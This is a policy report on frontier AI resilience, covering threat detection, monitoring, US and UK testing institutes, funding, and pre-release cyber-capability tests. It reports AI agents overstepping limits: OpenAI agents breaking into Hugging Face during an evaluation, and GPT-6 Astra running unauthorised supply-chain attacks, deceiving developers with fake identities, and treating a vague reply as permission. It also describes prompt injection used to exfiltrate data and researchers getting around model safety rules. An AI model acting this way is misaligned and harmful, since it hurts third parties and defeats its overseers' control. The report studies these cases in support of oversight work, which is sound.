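# Resilience of Frontier AI Systems as a National Security Concern: Detecting Threats Early and Monitoring in Real Time

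## What resilience, monitoring and threat detection mean for frontier AI

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Their developers use them in-house, sell access to them online and sometimes publish them for anyone to download. AI resilience is the ability of these systems, and of what depends on them, to resist attack, misuse and failure, to keep essential functions running and to recover. Treating AI resilience as a national security matter would put it in the same category as the resilience of power grids and telephone networks, which governments already protect for that reason.

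Much of the proposal relies on two methods. Preemptive threat detection means finding a dangerous capability, a hostile actor or a fault before it causes harm. Real-time monitoring means observing a system while it runs, fast enough to stop or limit a harmful act.

### Resilience, security and safety

Engineers and governments define resilience in nearly the same terms. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it for computer systems as the ability to anticipate trouble, withstand it, recover from it and adapt afterwards. A resilient system may run in a degraded state for a while, as long as it still performs its essential functions. The *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (Biden, 2024) gave US agencies a similar definition, which begins with preparation and ends with rapid recovery. The White House's *National Resilience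 Strategy* (2026) uses the term more loosely, to describe a strategic capability that deters adversaries, and it discusses AI mainly as a technology to build and adopt.

For a frontier model, preparing might mean testing it and keeping a trusted copy. Withstanding an attack means the attack fails or does limited damage. A service might keep working by falling back on a smaller model or on people with a written procedure. Recovery means restoring the original model to a state its users have reason to trust.

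Security is about keeping attackers out, and safety is about avoiding harm. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) counts resilience as part of security, but an example shows how the three differ. If a hospital uses a model to draft medication orders, tampering by an outsider is a security failure, and a fatal dose drafted by the untampered model is a safety failure. If a flood takes the data centre offline and the ward has no other way to write orders, that is a resilience failure, even though nobody attacked the model and it didn't draft a bad order.

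These aims can conflict. Keeping spare copies of a model in several buildings speeds up recovery but gives thieves more places to steal it from. Switching off a misbehaving model is usually the safe choice, but it cuts off anyone relying on it.

Li and Zhu (2025), in *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience*, regard absolute security as neither achievable nor affordable, and they trace how defenders stopped aiming for it. Defenders put firewalls around their networks in the 1990s, turned to monitoring activity inside them in the 2000s, and in the 2010s began hunting for intruders before an alarm went off. NIST notes that intruders have stayed in systems for months or years before anyone noticed, and that in the worst case nobody ever does. Many of the techniques it recommends, such as duplicating components or dividing a network into compartments, therefore work whether or not anyone detects the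 intruder. Only two of them, analytic monitoring and contextual awareness, deal directly with detection. Detection is therefore one part of resilience, and a plan that relies on it alone fails the first time an intruder is missed.

### Two meanings of "AI resilience"

Many writers use "AI resilience" differently, to mean society's ability to cope with AI. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* contrasts safeguards that developers apply to the model with adaptation outside it, in institutions and infrastructure. Imagining the Digital Future's *Hundreds of global technology experts call for resilience infrastructure and radical change* is also about people and institutions. In that survey, 82% of the experts expected AI to have a significantly larger role in daily life and key social systems within ten years.

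This report is about the resilience of AI systems, such as a bank keeping a second model ready in case its first one fails. Teaching the bank's staff to doubt a familiar voice on the telephone builds society's resilience to AI, which is a separate subject. The two overlap when, for example, a water company fixes a software vulnerability before an attacker using AI finds it. The company has adapted to AI, and it also depends less on monitoring by others.

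### Four sources of trouble

Hostile people can use a model as a tool. In the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude to attack organisations. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told a US House subcommittee that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used AI agents at every stage of cyberattacks. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. He said this misuse is hard to spot because an agent that finds flaws in software is equally useful to people who want to repair them.

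Theft or sabotage of the model itself is a different problem. An intruder might copy the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, and run it on machines the developer will never see. A saboteur might slip corrupt examples into the training data. Someone can also take much of a model's ability without breaking in, by training a second model on its answers. Meserole calls this adversarial distillation when it is done on an industrial scale and against the provider's terms, and he warns that the abilities carry over while the safeguards do not. The Forum's members have a commercial interest in stopping the practice, which is a reason to be careful about how large he says the threat is, but not much reason to doubt that distillation works this way.

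A developer's or customer's own agents may act beyond their authority, as OpenAI's did in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Sometimes an outsider causes an agent to do this. Meserole describes the risk of an agent that can read private data, takes in text from untrusted places and can send messages out. An attacker who plants instructions in the untrusted text may get the agent to send them the private data. Withholding one of the three abilities reduces the danger but makes the agent less useful.

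The last source is the loss of a model on which essential services depend. For example, a grid operator might lose the AI assistant that its control room uses to sort faults in the middle of a storm. A model that still runs can also be lost if nobody can trust it, because it is then not much better than none. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), work through a scenario in which an adversary corrupts a source of documents that a grid operator's assistant consults. The assistant recommends a switching action that looks reasonable but is unsafe, and a tired operator accepts it. Other tools then reuse the same wrong information, and the strain spreads to neighbouring systems. The scenario is hypothetical, but the underlying worry is sound, because otherwise unconnected organisations may rely on the same model and can then fail together.

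The scenario also begins as sabotage and ends as the failure of an essential service. The four sources are where trouble starts, and a single incident can involve several of them.

### Where anyone can watch

A model passes through up to five places where someone might observe it, and different people hold the view at each.

| Place | Who can watch | What they can see | What escapes them |
|---|---|---|---|
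| Training | The developer, and any outside testers it admits | Training data, test results, changes between versions | How real users will behave |
| Internal deployment (use within the company) | The developer | Commands, files and network connections of staff and agents | Whatever the company does not log |
| The developer's public service | The developer | Account and payment details, requests, answers, use of tools through the service | What a user does with an answer elsewhere |
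| Other companies' clouds | The cloud company, and the developer as far as contracts allow | The customer's identity and volume of use, sometimes the content | The same customer's activity with other providers |
| Copies on machines the developer does not control | Whoever runs the machine | Potentially everything | The developer sees nothing, and victims see only the effects |

The table has no row for governments. At the first two places it lists, governments depend on what developers show them, even for the models that matter most to them, such as those above the classified threshold for cyber capability under US Executive Order 14409. At the places further down, they can also use what police and intelligence services learn from victims and networks.

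The developer can see less further down the table, but the danger does not shrink along with its view. Internal deployment may involve a stronger model than any the public can use, with nobody outside the company monitoring it. If a hostile group buys half its access from the developer and half through a cloud company, each company has only half the evidence, and each half may look innocent. The last row covers stolen models and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. In these cases, the attacker may be able to see more of how the model is used than anyone else.

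Customers also lose track of some of the AI they use. Thapa and colleagues use the term "shadow AI" for tools that employees adopt without approval, security review or logging. A power company with a lot of shadow AI does not know which models it depends on, so it cannot plan for losing one.

### How to judge a detector

An anti-theft gate at a shop door illustrates base rate, detection rate and false-positive rate. Suppose 10,000 customers leave in a day and 10 of them have stolen something. The base rate is the share of monitored activity that is harmful, here 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%. The gate sounds for 9 of the 10 thieves, so its detection rate is 90%. It also sounds for 1% of the honest customers, which is its false-positive rate.

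One per cent seems small, but it comes to about 100 honest people. The guard hears roughly 109 alarms in the day and 9 of them, one in twelve, point to a thief. With *b* for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-positive rate:

share of alarms that are real = (*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

If theft becomes ten times rarer, the same gate at the same setting gives about 110 false alarms for every true one. The gate works as well as before, but honest customers now outnumber thieves by more.

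Coverage is the share of relevant activity that a method can observe. If four in ten customers leave by a side door with no gate, coverage is 60%, and the shop catches 54% of thieves (0.6 × 0.9) if thieves choose their doors the way other customers do. Thieves who know about the gate take the side door, so the share caught is lower. Similarly, a coverage figure for all users can overstate how well a system observes its real targets, the few who want to avoid it.

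Time to detection is the time from the start of a harmful event until someone able to act learns of it. An alarm gate sounds within a second of a theft, whereas a monthly stock count may reveal the same theft weeks later. If no guard hears the alarm, the time to detection keeps increasing. Once a guard does hear it, the thief must still be caught, so Thapa and colleagues list the delay between detection and containment as a test that AI in essential services should pass.

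False alarms are a bigger problem for frontier AI. Suppose a hypothetical service handles 100 million conversations a day, of which 100 are seriously harmful. A detector with the gate's 90% detection rate and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the gate's, would find 90 of the harmful conversations and flag about 100,000 harmless ones. The operator could reduce the false alarms by making the detector less sensitive, but it would then miss more of the harmful conversations.

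Detection rates are also less reliable than they look. NIST advises testers to pair any measure of accuracy with realistic test data that represent the expected conditions of use. This is reasonable but hard to do here, because attackers change their methods, and a detection rate measured on last year's attacks may not hold for this year's.

### Before harm and during harm

A shopkeeper who wants to prevent theft would want to know that a new tool for removing security tags is on sale. To stop a theft in progress, the shopkeeper needs to know who is walking through the door with what, and neither piece of information can replace the other.

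To detect threats before they cause harm, analysts can use tests of a model's abilities, intelligence about hostile groups, and trends across successive models as evidence of what could happen. Much of this evidence requires no user data. Meserole argues that the hacking skills of 2026's models should not have surprised anyone, because the signs had been public for nearly two years. In the summer of 2024, an AI agent found and repaired a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. By late spring 2025, researchers at Berkeley had used leading models to find 15 previously unknown flaws in public software, and Google reported about 20 more that summer. Different teams produced these counts with different tools, so they show that hacking skills were improving but not how fast. Still, an analyst could have collected them without time pressure and had a warning ready before any particular attack.

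Detecting harm as it happens requires a live record of requests, commands and network connections, tied to an account or machine that someone can cut off. It also requires a baseline of normal behaviour, measured while the system is healthy, so that changes can be recognised. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for AI used for safety-critical or homeland security purposes to be "instrumented to detect performance shifts" and to warn of malicious activity such as data poisoning, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Trump AI plan pushes critical infrastructure to use AI for cyber defense* (2025). CyberScoop noted that the plan left open which systems count as safety-critical.

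Tests can show that a model is able to break into a network, but not who is currently trying to use it that way. Live logs can record those attempts, but they contain no trace of an ability that no user has called on yet. Li and Zhu describe slow intrusions whose first signs, such as an odd login or unusual traffic, look harmless individually and make sense only alongside events from weeks or months earlier. To catch these intrusions, a monitor has to keep old records and search them again, and nearly all of those records will belong to people who did nothing wrong.

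## What making AI resilience a national security priority would require

In August 2026 Microsoft, Google and many other companies signed OpenAI's call for stronger defences against hacking by AI, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI reveals group calling for greater cybersecurity protection against AI*. Signatories that do nothing face no penalty, and the call gives no official the right to inspect anything. A government can likewise declare AI resilience a national security priority without creating penalties or inspection powers. For the declaration to change much, the government has to decide which systems are covered, who is responsible for them, what that person may legally demand, how much money and classified information they get, and what result would count as success.

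Most proposals in the United States rely on one small office, the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which was called CAISI until autumn 2026. Its staff test frontier AI models under voluntary agreements with the developers.

### Whether frontier AI belongs with nuclear power and aviation

Governments already supervise a few industries closely because one failure could kill many people. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, calls these industries "security-critical" and argues that frontier AI development should count as one. An industry qualifies if its worst case could kill at least thousands of people within months. Ortega applies this test to civil nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms, then to AI, and concludes that the rules those industries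 follow after accidents could also be used for AI.

For nuclear power, the evidence is a 1975 US government study, which estimated that a reactor accident could cause up to 3,000 deaths soon afterwards and up to 60,000 from cancer. In aviation, a collision between two airliners at Tenerife in 1977 killed 583 people, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000. An escaped pandemic pathogen could kill tens of millions, according to one estimate. For AI, Ortega relies on scenarios in which a model helps someone build a biological weapon or bring down a power grid, or escapes its developer's control and does these things itself.

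The AI deaths are hypothetical, but a lack of past deaths doesn't rule AI out, because governments regulate reactors mostly for the harm they might cause. Of the events Ortega lists from other industries, only 11 September clearly passes the test on recorded deaths, and that was a deliberate attack. Chernobyl killed two workers within hours and 22 more in the following month, and the estimate of 4,000 deaths from cancer covers a much longer period. An anthrax leak in the Soviet Union in 1979 killed 68. Ortega includes COVID-19 as a guide to the scale a laboratory leak could reach.

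The weaker step is the claim that AI is close to posing such a threat. Ortega conceded that publicly available models did not seem very dangerous in March 2025, but argued from the speed of change, noting that OpenAI's rating of its own leading models had gone from "low" to "medium" risk in about seven months. Two ratings on a company's own scale are weak evidence of a trend. Later events support the argument better. Anthropic judged the hacking abilities of its Mythos Preview model too dangerous for public release, as Rosen and Covino recount in *After Mythos*, a May 2026 playbook from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Two months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Both events are far more relevant to the power-grid scenario than to the biological one, and both fell far short of Ortega's threshold.

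Even if AI passes, the test doesn't settle what kind of supervision it needs. Chemical plants would pass too, since the gas leak at Bhopal in 1984 killed thousands. A reactor stays where it was built and an aviation regulator can ground every aircraft of one type, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once it has been released. Governments also started out knowing more about nuclear technology than companies did, because government laboratories such as Los Alamos developed it, while companies know more about AI than governments do. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), puts the private share of US computing capacity at almost 94%.

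Dangerous biology is probably the closest match, because a pathogen sample, like a set of model weights, is small and easy to copy. The duty to report incidents and near misses carries over best from all three industries. The power to shut down an operation carries over less easily, and the proposals for AI mostly avoid it.

### How much time there is

On 22 June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a rare joint warning about frontier AI. Officials said the technology would soon make hackers much more capable and called for urgent action, according to Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns* (2026). Hindustan Times' *AI-powered cyber threats are months away, not years* quoted the line "The timeline is not years, it is months."

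In the Five Eyes statement, the months refer to how soon AI models will exceed industry's expectations, although headlines made them sound like a date for the first attack. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) quoted another passage, warning that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date in months. The agencies also said that AI was already making attacks faster and more sophisticated. A company that reviews its defences once a year should probably worry more about outdated assumptions than about a particular attack.

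The three-page statement named no company or model, so outsiders can't check the judgement behind it. Public evidence is patchy. IBTimes UK's *Spy Agencies Say AI Cyber Threats Are Only Months Away* (2026), citing the security firm Gambit Security, described a lone attacker who broke into nine public bodies in Mexico with help from the AI products Claude Code and GPT-4.1. The case is useful evidence of what one person can now do. The article also reported a 340% rise in AI-powered attacks in 2026, but that figure deserves little weight because it came from unnamed cybersecurity firms, which sell protection against such attacks.

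Rosen and Covino estimate that Chinese AI is roughly seven to eight months behind the American frontier. If so, when a US developer finds a dangerous ability in a new model, defenders have about that long before China builds a model with the same ability. Theft of the model's weights would eliminate that lead time, and the gap may differ from one ability to another.

Other experts think AI is speeding up a familiar threat. Catriona Robinson, who heads New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, told organisations that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack, and advised them to get the foundations right. The Five Eyes statement similarly recommends installing software patches quickly, tightening control over who can log in, and taking systems off the internet if they don't need to be there. An expert quoted in CPO Magazine wants those basics paid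 for before public money is spent on AI defences. Another, in SC Media, argued that organisations with good security practices could handle the threats, but added that this might change. That expert was responding to an OpenAI post from December 2025, before Mythos.

Both camps give a water company nearly the same instructions. They disagree about what a government should buy first, and the right choice depends on whether ordinary defences can keep up with attackers. If attackers exploit a flaw within hours of its discovery, a firm that patches monthly is exposed even if it follows its own policy. Many firms don't meet even that standard. About 612,000 British businesses reported a breach or attack in 2025/26, according to a government survey cited by IBTimes UK. Basic defences protect against attackers whether or not they use AI, so they are the safer first purchase. But they give no warning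 of what the next model can do, and they would not have kept OpenAI's agents inside their test.

### Three plans

The IAPS playbook contains ten recommendations, and its main strength is that it assigns most of the work to specific agencies. The National Security Agency would offer voluntary threat detection to AI developers and to the data centres that hold their model weights. The Department of Energy's laboratories would work with critical infrastructure operators on AI tools that find and repair flaws. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates US intelligence, would track rival countries' chips, models and researchers.

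ODNI would also define measurable signs that a dangerous capability is approaching and attach a response to each, such as stronger export controls or more money for automated defence. Attaching responses to warning signs would do the most to turn a priority into a duty, because an official with no agreed response can commission another study instead of acting.

Egan and colleagues organise the CNAS report around three capacities that a government needs: situational awareness (knowing what models can do and what that implies for national security), policy agility (the ability to change rules quickly when the evidence changes) and incident response (containing the damage). Each is supposed to help the others. Officials who know about a new capability can write a narrower rule, and they can learn from a badly handled incident what they had failed to notice. For policy agility, the report recommends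 contingency plans for AI risk scenarios, a working group across agencies and regular reports to Congress. These are sensible preparations, though a working group may not lead to any change.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published in June 2026, asks Congress to make CAISSI permanent and, once the centre has the staff for it, to require an evaluation of the most capable models before public release. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which followed in October, proposes that governments impose duties all along the supply chain, requiring developers, inference providers (services that host and run models), deployers (organisations that offer models or AI applications to end users) and users to secure the systems they control.

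Dividing the work this way makes sense because no single party sees all of a model's use. But a regulator can inspect a handful of developers, not every dental practice that uses a chatbot, so a duty on users may amount to advice unless insurers or the practice's own regulator enforce it. OpenAI also has an interest in spreading the duties widely, particularly after its own agents got out.

| | Rosen and Covino | Egan and colleagues | OpenAI, June 2026 |
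|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | ODNI gathers the information, with CAISSI | CAISSI leads on AI risks; White House bodies run a working group | CAISSI, under a Cabinet-level official |
| Force of law | A statute for CAISSI; agreements with developers stay voluntary | Mandatory testing and information sharing planned in case voluntary methods fail | Mandatory evaluation, with no power to block release |
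| How government learns of danger | Intelligence combined with industry reports and tests | Developers' reports and protected whistleblowers | Evaluations, incident reports and independent assessments |
| In an emergency | A reserve of vetted experts and a rapid assessment council | Rehearsed responses and a review afterwards | Companies report critical incidents involving deployed models |

Rules on AI resilience would need to cover models that companies use internally, not only those they release. Executive Order 14409 uses a classified benchmark to select the models it covers, and OpenAI's proposed mandatory evaluation would come before public release. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI during an internal test, so a rule that starts at release would have come too late for them. Rosen and Covino write that existing testing agreements seem to cover only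 models meant for the public, and they want CAISSI to negotiate access to internal ones. OpenAI's June blueprint would partly fill this gap with periodic outside assessments that include internal use, but an incident like the Hugging Face attack could be missed between assessments.

The proposals also disagree about who should lead. An intelligence office can read intercepted messages and warn a developer about a particular hostile group, but it publishes little. A testing centre can explain its methods publicly but needs help to learn what foreign services are planning. Rosen and Covino would have ODNI pass warnings to agencies and companies at suitable levels of classification, which works only if someone at the company has clearance to read them. OpenAI asks for classified computers for CAISSI's tests. In October 2026, President Trump chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence,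 to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, which moved policy towards the intelligence agencies. But Clayton's task is to coordinate the government's efforts to keep the US lead in AI, which is a different job from running a clearing house for threat reports.

The definition of success is the least developed part. Rosen and Covino propose warning signs that would let a critic ask whether officials acted when a sign appeared, but they set no targets. A government could set some using the measures that apply to any detector. One target could be that CAISSI tests every model above the threshold before its developer uses it internally, and another that a developer's monitors find an escaped agent within an hour. The public would then know if a minister missed a target.

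### Ten million dollars a year

By November 2026, CAISSI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The White House had removed one director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in April, and his successor had resigned within months. The head of CAISSI's parent institute was filling in. CAISSI's allocation was $10 million a year.

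Rosen and Covino ask for at least $84 million a year. That would put CAISI level with UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, since the Associated Press puts the American budget at about an eighth of the British one. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July, gives the British institute almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. The funding ratios differ at least partly because Transformer counts half of a $10 million loan as American funding. Even $84 million is small compared with what the industry spends. Egan and colleagues expected Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft to invest as much as $320 billion in AI in 2025, and $84 million is about 26 cents for every $1,000 of that. Testers don't need to build data centres, but they have to hire from the same pool of people as these companies.

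Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House committee in July that CAISSI could use more resources and that testing experts can easily earn more elsewhere, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The committee had already voted unanimously for H.R. 9363, which would write the centre into law with $20 million a year. The bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thought the centre needed closer to $100 million, and the committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported that sum. Obernolte withdrew his amendment to raise the figure, saying that nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre needed. Transformer's sources pointed to a House rule that capped the figure at $20 million.

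More money would not by itself make officials act on test results. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Mythos and Fable 5 models. CAISSI seems to have tested the model days earlier, but Transformer found that the results had little influence on the decision, which emerged from a contest among presidential advisers. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, after the department lifted the restrictions. The government then went back to letting companies decide which customers to trust, according to the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why*. Meanwhile, OpenAI and Google had legally supplied Singapore-based subsidiaries of Chinese companies that the Pentagon lists as having likely military ties. The United States did have legal authority over frontier models, but it came from a trade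 power that officials extended beyond its intended purpose, and it did not address dangerous domestic customers.

UK AISI has no regulatory powers either, yet Transformer credits it with more influence and attributes this partly to its close ties with other agencies. OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents for their mid-2026 models list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISSI found. CAISSI may have found flaws that nobody published, but the comparison suggests that staff and trusted contacts can achieve a fair amount before Congress passes a law.

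A weak testing centre could also undermine OpenAI's proposal for mandatory evaluation. Under the proposal, if CAISSI missed its legal deadline for lack of staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. This clause prevents pointless delay when the centre is well funded, but with a budget of $10 million it could become the usual route to release, and Congress could weaken the safeguard by not raising that budget. OpenAI says the centre should have the capacity before the duty begins, so Congress would need to fund it first.

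CAISSI still answers to the same president after the midterm elections of November 2026, but any bill that has not become law when the new Congress sits in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Transformer had predicted that lawmakers would return after the elections to a broader draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, which would authorise $100 million and have CAISSI license the auditors of AI companies. Members of both parties already wanted a larger budget, so the spending cap may be a bigger obstacle than party control.

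### Self-policing and the costs of security status

The Trump administration's case for leaving more to the companies is that they build the models and employ most of the people who understand them, and that rules written in advance may guard against the wrong danger while reducing the American lead over China. Vice President Vance warned in Paris in February 2025 that overly restrictive rules could paralyse a promising technology. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the testing centre CAISI that June, he complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). But he kept the centre working on hacking, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks. In September 2026 Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under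 the voluntary White House Accord.

Much of what the public knows about AI misuse comes from companies policing themselves. Anthropic, for example, published a 154-page report in September 2026 covering nine months of misuse. But companies choose what goes into such reports, and the Associated Press notes that they can also limit what outside evaluators see or stop using them. In The Indian Express' *For AI governance, hard laws over hollow words* (2026), a former Indian technology minister praises Anthropic's openness but concludes that only a legal body with power to compel disclosure and audit systems would be enough. The administration also did not rely on self-policing when it became alarmed about Mythos.

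Its critics do not all want more state power, either. In *Locked Down*, Leicht accepts that the security risks are real and expects them to lead governments to take control of the technology. He worries that each step restricts information and concentrates power in intelligence agencies or political appointees, and that some of this remains even after officials reverse course. He would look for security measures that also spread power.

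Secrecy is the most immediate of these problems. In June, Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former White House adviser, argued that the supposedly voluntary testing order had become a licensing system whose requirements nobody knew, not even officials. He also considered the dangers serious, and had said so while in government. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into a network would help attackers. But developers can hardly meet a standard they aren't allowed to read, and if the public sees neither the standard nor the results, it has to trust the government.

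Secrecy also makes political interference harder to spot. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House, and that a White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might soften findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre prominence and money. Both could happen. CAISSI has stopped publishing summaries of its findings with the dangerous details removed. Publishing one for each finding would let outsiders notice if politics began to influence the conclusions.

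The Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* opposes broad duties on AI companies to identify their customers, out of concern about surveillance. In its example, a developer has to ask a business how many accounts it wants, what share will do cyber-related work and what that work is, then keep the logs for at least 30 days. The institute argues that regulators would struggle to separate risky work from routine work, and that researchers who improve everyone's defences might leave the field to avoid the scrutiny. It would first try harsher penalties, better-funded enforcement and stronger basic security. Penalties do little against a foreign intelligence service whose officers will never stand trial, so they can't replace monitoring for the threats that matter most here. The privacy objection is much stronger against a rule that covers every customer than against one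 limited to the most dangerous capabilities, and the institute itself accepts identity checks for early access to the most advanced systems in critical areas.

Large AI firms may gain from these measures. When the head of Anthropic called for a slower pace of development in September, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya said that a slowdown would also protect the market leader. OpenAI's June blueprint would limit mandatory evaluation to the most capable systems, which would spare most start-ups. It would also override state laws on the same risks, so OpenAI would face one set of rules instead of several. Restricted access also favors some customers over others. According to Hyperdimensional, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small set of US companies in June at the government's request. Those companies could use it to find their own weaknesses, but their competitors couldn't buy it.

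## Testing models for dangerous capabilities before release

Before releasing a new model, developers test how dangerous it is by asking it to do dangerous tasks in a setting where no harm should result. They also let a few government institutes and private firms run other tests. Some of the most detailed public results on hacking come from UK AISI. The US government set up its own review in June 2026 through Executive Order 14409, but the test is classified, and by mid-October the White House had not published the rules for companies.

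### From a harm to a release decision

Testers start by choosing a harm specific enough to test, such as "the model takes over a company's network without human help" rather than "cyberattacks." A network takeover has a beginning and an end, and testers can check whether it succeeded.

Testers then build tasks that stand in for the harm. The simplest are puzzles that each test one skill. A cyber range is more demanding because the model has to work its way through a simulated network of many machines, from one end to the other. In chemistry and biology, the full task would mean making a weapon, so testers rely on exam questions and on measuring uplift, the help a model gives a person beyond what that person already knows. Good tasks are kept secret, since a model that saw the questions in training may only be remembering the answers. For that reason, Scale AI withheld the questions from a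 chemistry test it built with CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

Next, the testers run the model with the tools a capable attacker would give it, such as a command line. They often switch off its safeguards to see what the model can do if those safeguards fail. They test the safeguards separately. UK AISI's staff needed minutes to find a general way around the safety rules of one generation of models and several hours for a later one, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

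Someone also has to read the record of each test run. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies tests of agents, told the Associated Press that earlier methods checked only the outcome, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. An agent could pass such a test despite making a huge mistake along the way.

The testers compare the result with a threshold, which they should set before the test so that nobody can adjust it to fit the result. A threshold might be one complete network takeover in ten attempts. The right threshold depends on how much risk the developer or the government is willing to accept, so no experiment can determine it.

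Finally, the developer decides whether to release the model, add safeguards, restrict it to vetted customers or hold it back. UK AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI then released the model with stricter safeguards on risky cybersecurity help and an extra security check for customers who wanted broader access, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. UK AISI published its findings two weeks after the release, so companies defending their own networks did not learn how capable the model was until then.

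### UK AISI's simulated networks

In April 2026, UK AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average.

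The Decoder reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. Anthropic gave its partners the later version, so the first test may have understated the capabilities of the model they received.

The Last Ones represents a small, weakly defended network with a planted route through it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, UK AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger defences and no planted route, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs it finished, and that an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved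 it.

The attacks were cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The range had automated protection on its machines but no security staff watching for intruders. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access than UK AISI intended, so they began roughly where an intruder would be after breaking in.

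Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. It also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The lack of a security team is probably the test's most important gap. Fifteen hours is a long time for an intruder to go unnoticed if someone is watching, but many organisations have nobody on duty overnight.

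### Testing what a model does unasked

A model can have a dangerous skill and use it only when told to. In September 2026 UK AISI reported on a simulation that tested whether GPT-6 Astra would attack targets its instructions had not authorised. UK AISI gave the model a security task and counted how often it carried out a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install) on software outside the task. OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block such activity, were off.

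Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out a complete attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. GPT-6 Astra created fake identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. The 29.2% is therefore harder to interpret, since a human contractor might read the same reply as a yes. But when UK AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, the model still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet.

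OpenAI, by contrast, described GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In OpenAI's own simulation of 54,218 tasks, GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. That is about one flag per 1,600 tasks for GPT-6 Astra and one per 740 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

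Both findings could be right, because a model can improve in one setting and get worse in another. Judging by the cases OpenAI flagged, its simulation resembled office and software work, where little would prompt a model to attack anyone. UK AISI used earlier incidents to create situations where an attack was more likely. Its test deserves more weight in a national security assessment, because a low average over thousands of routine tasks can hide a high rate of attacks in the few situations where they would do serious damage.

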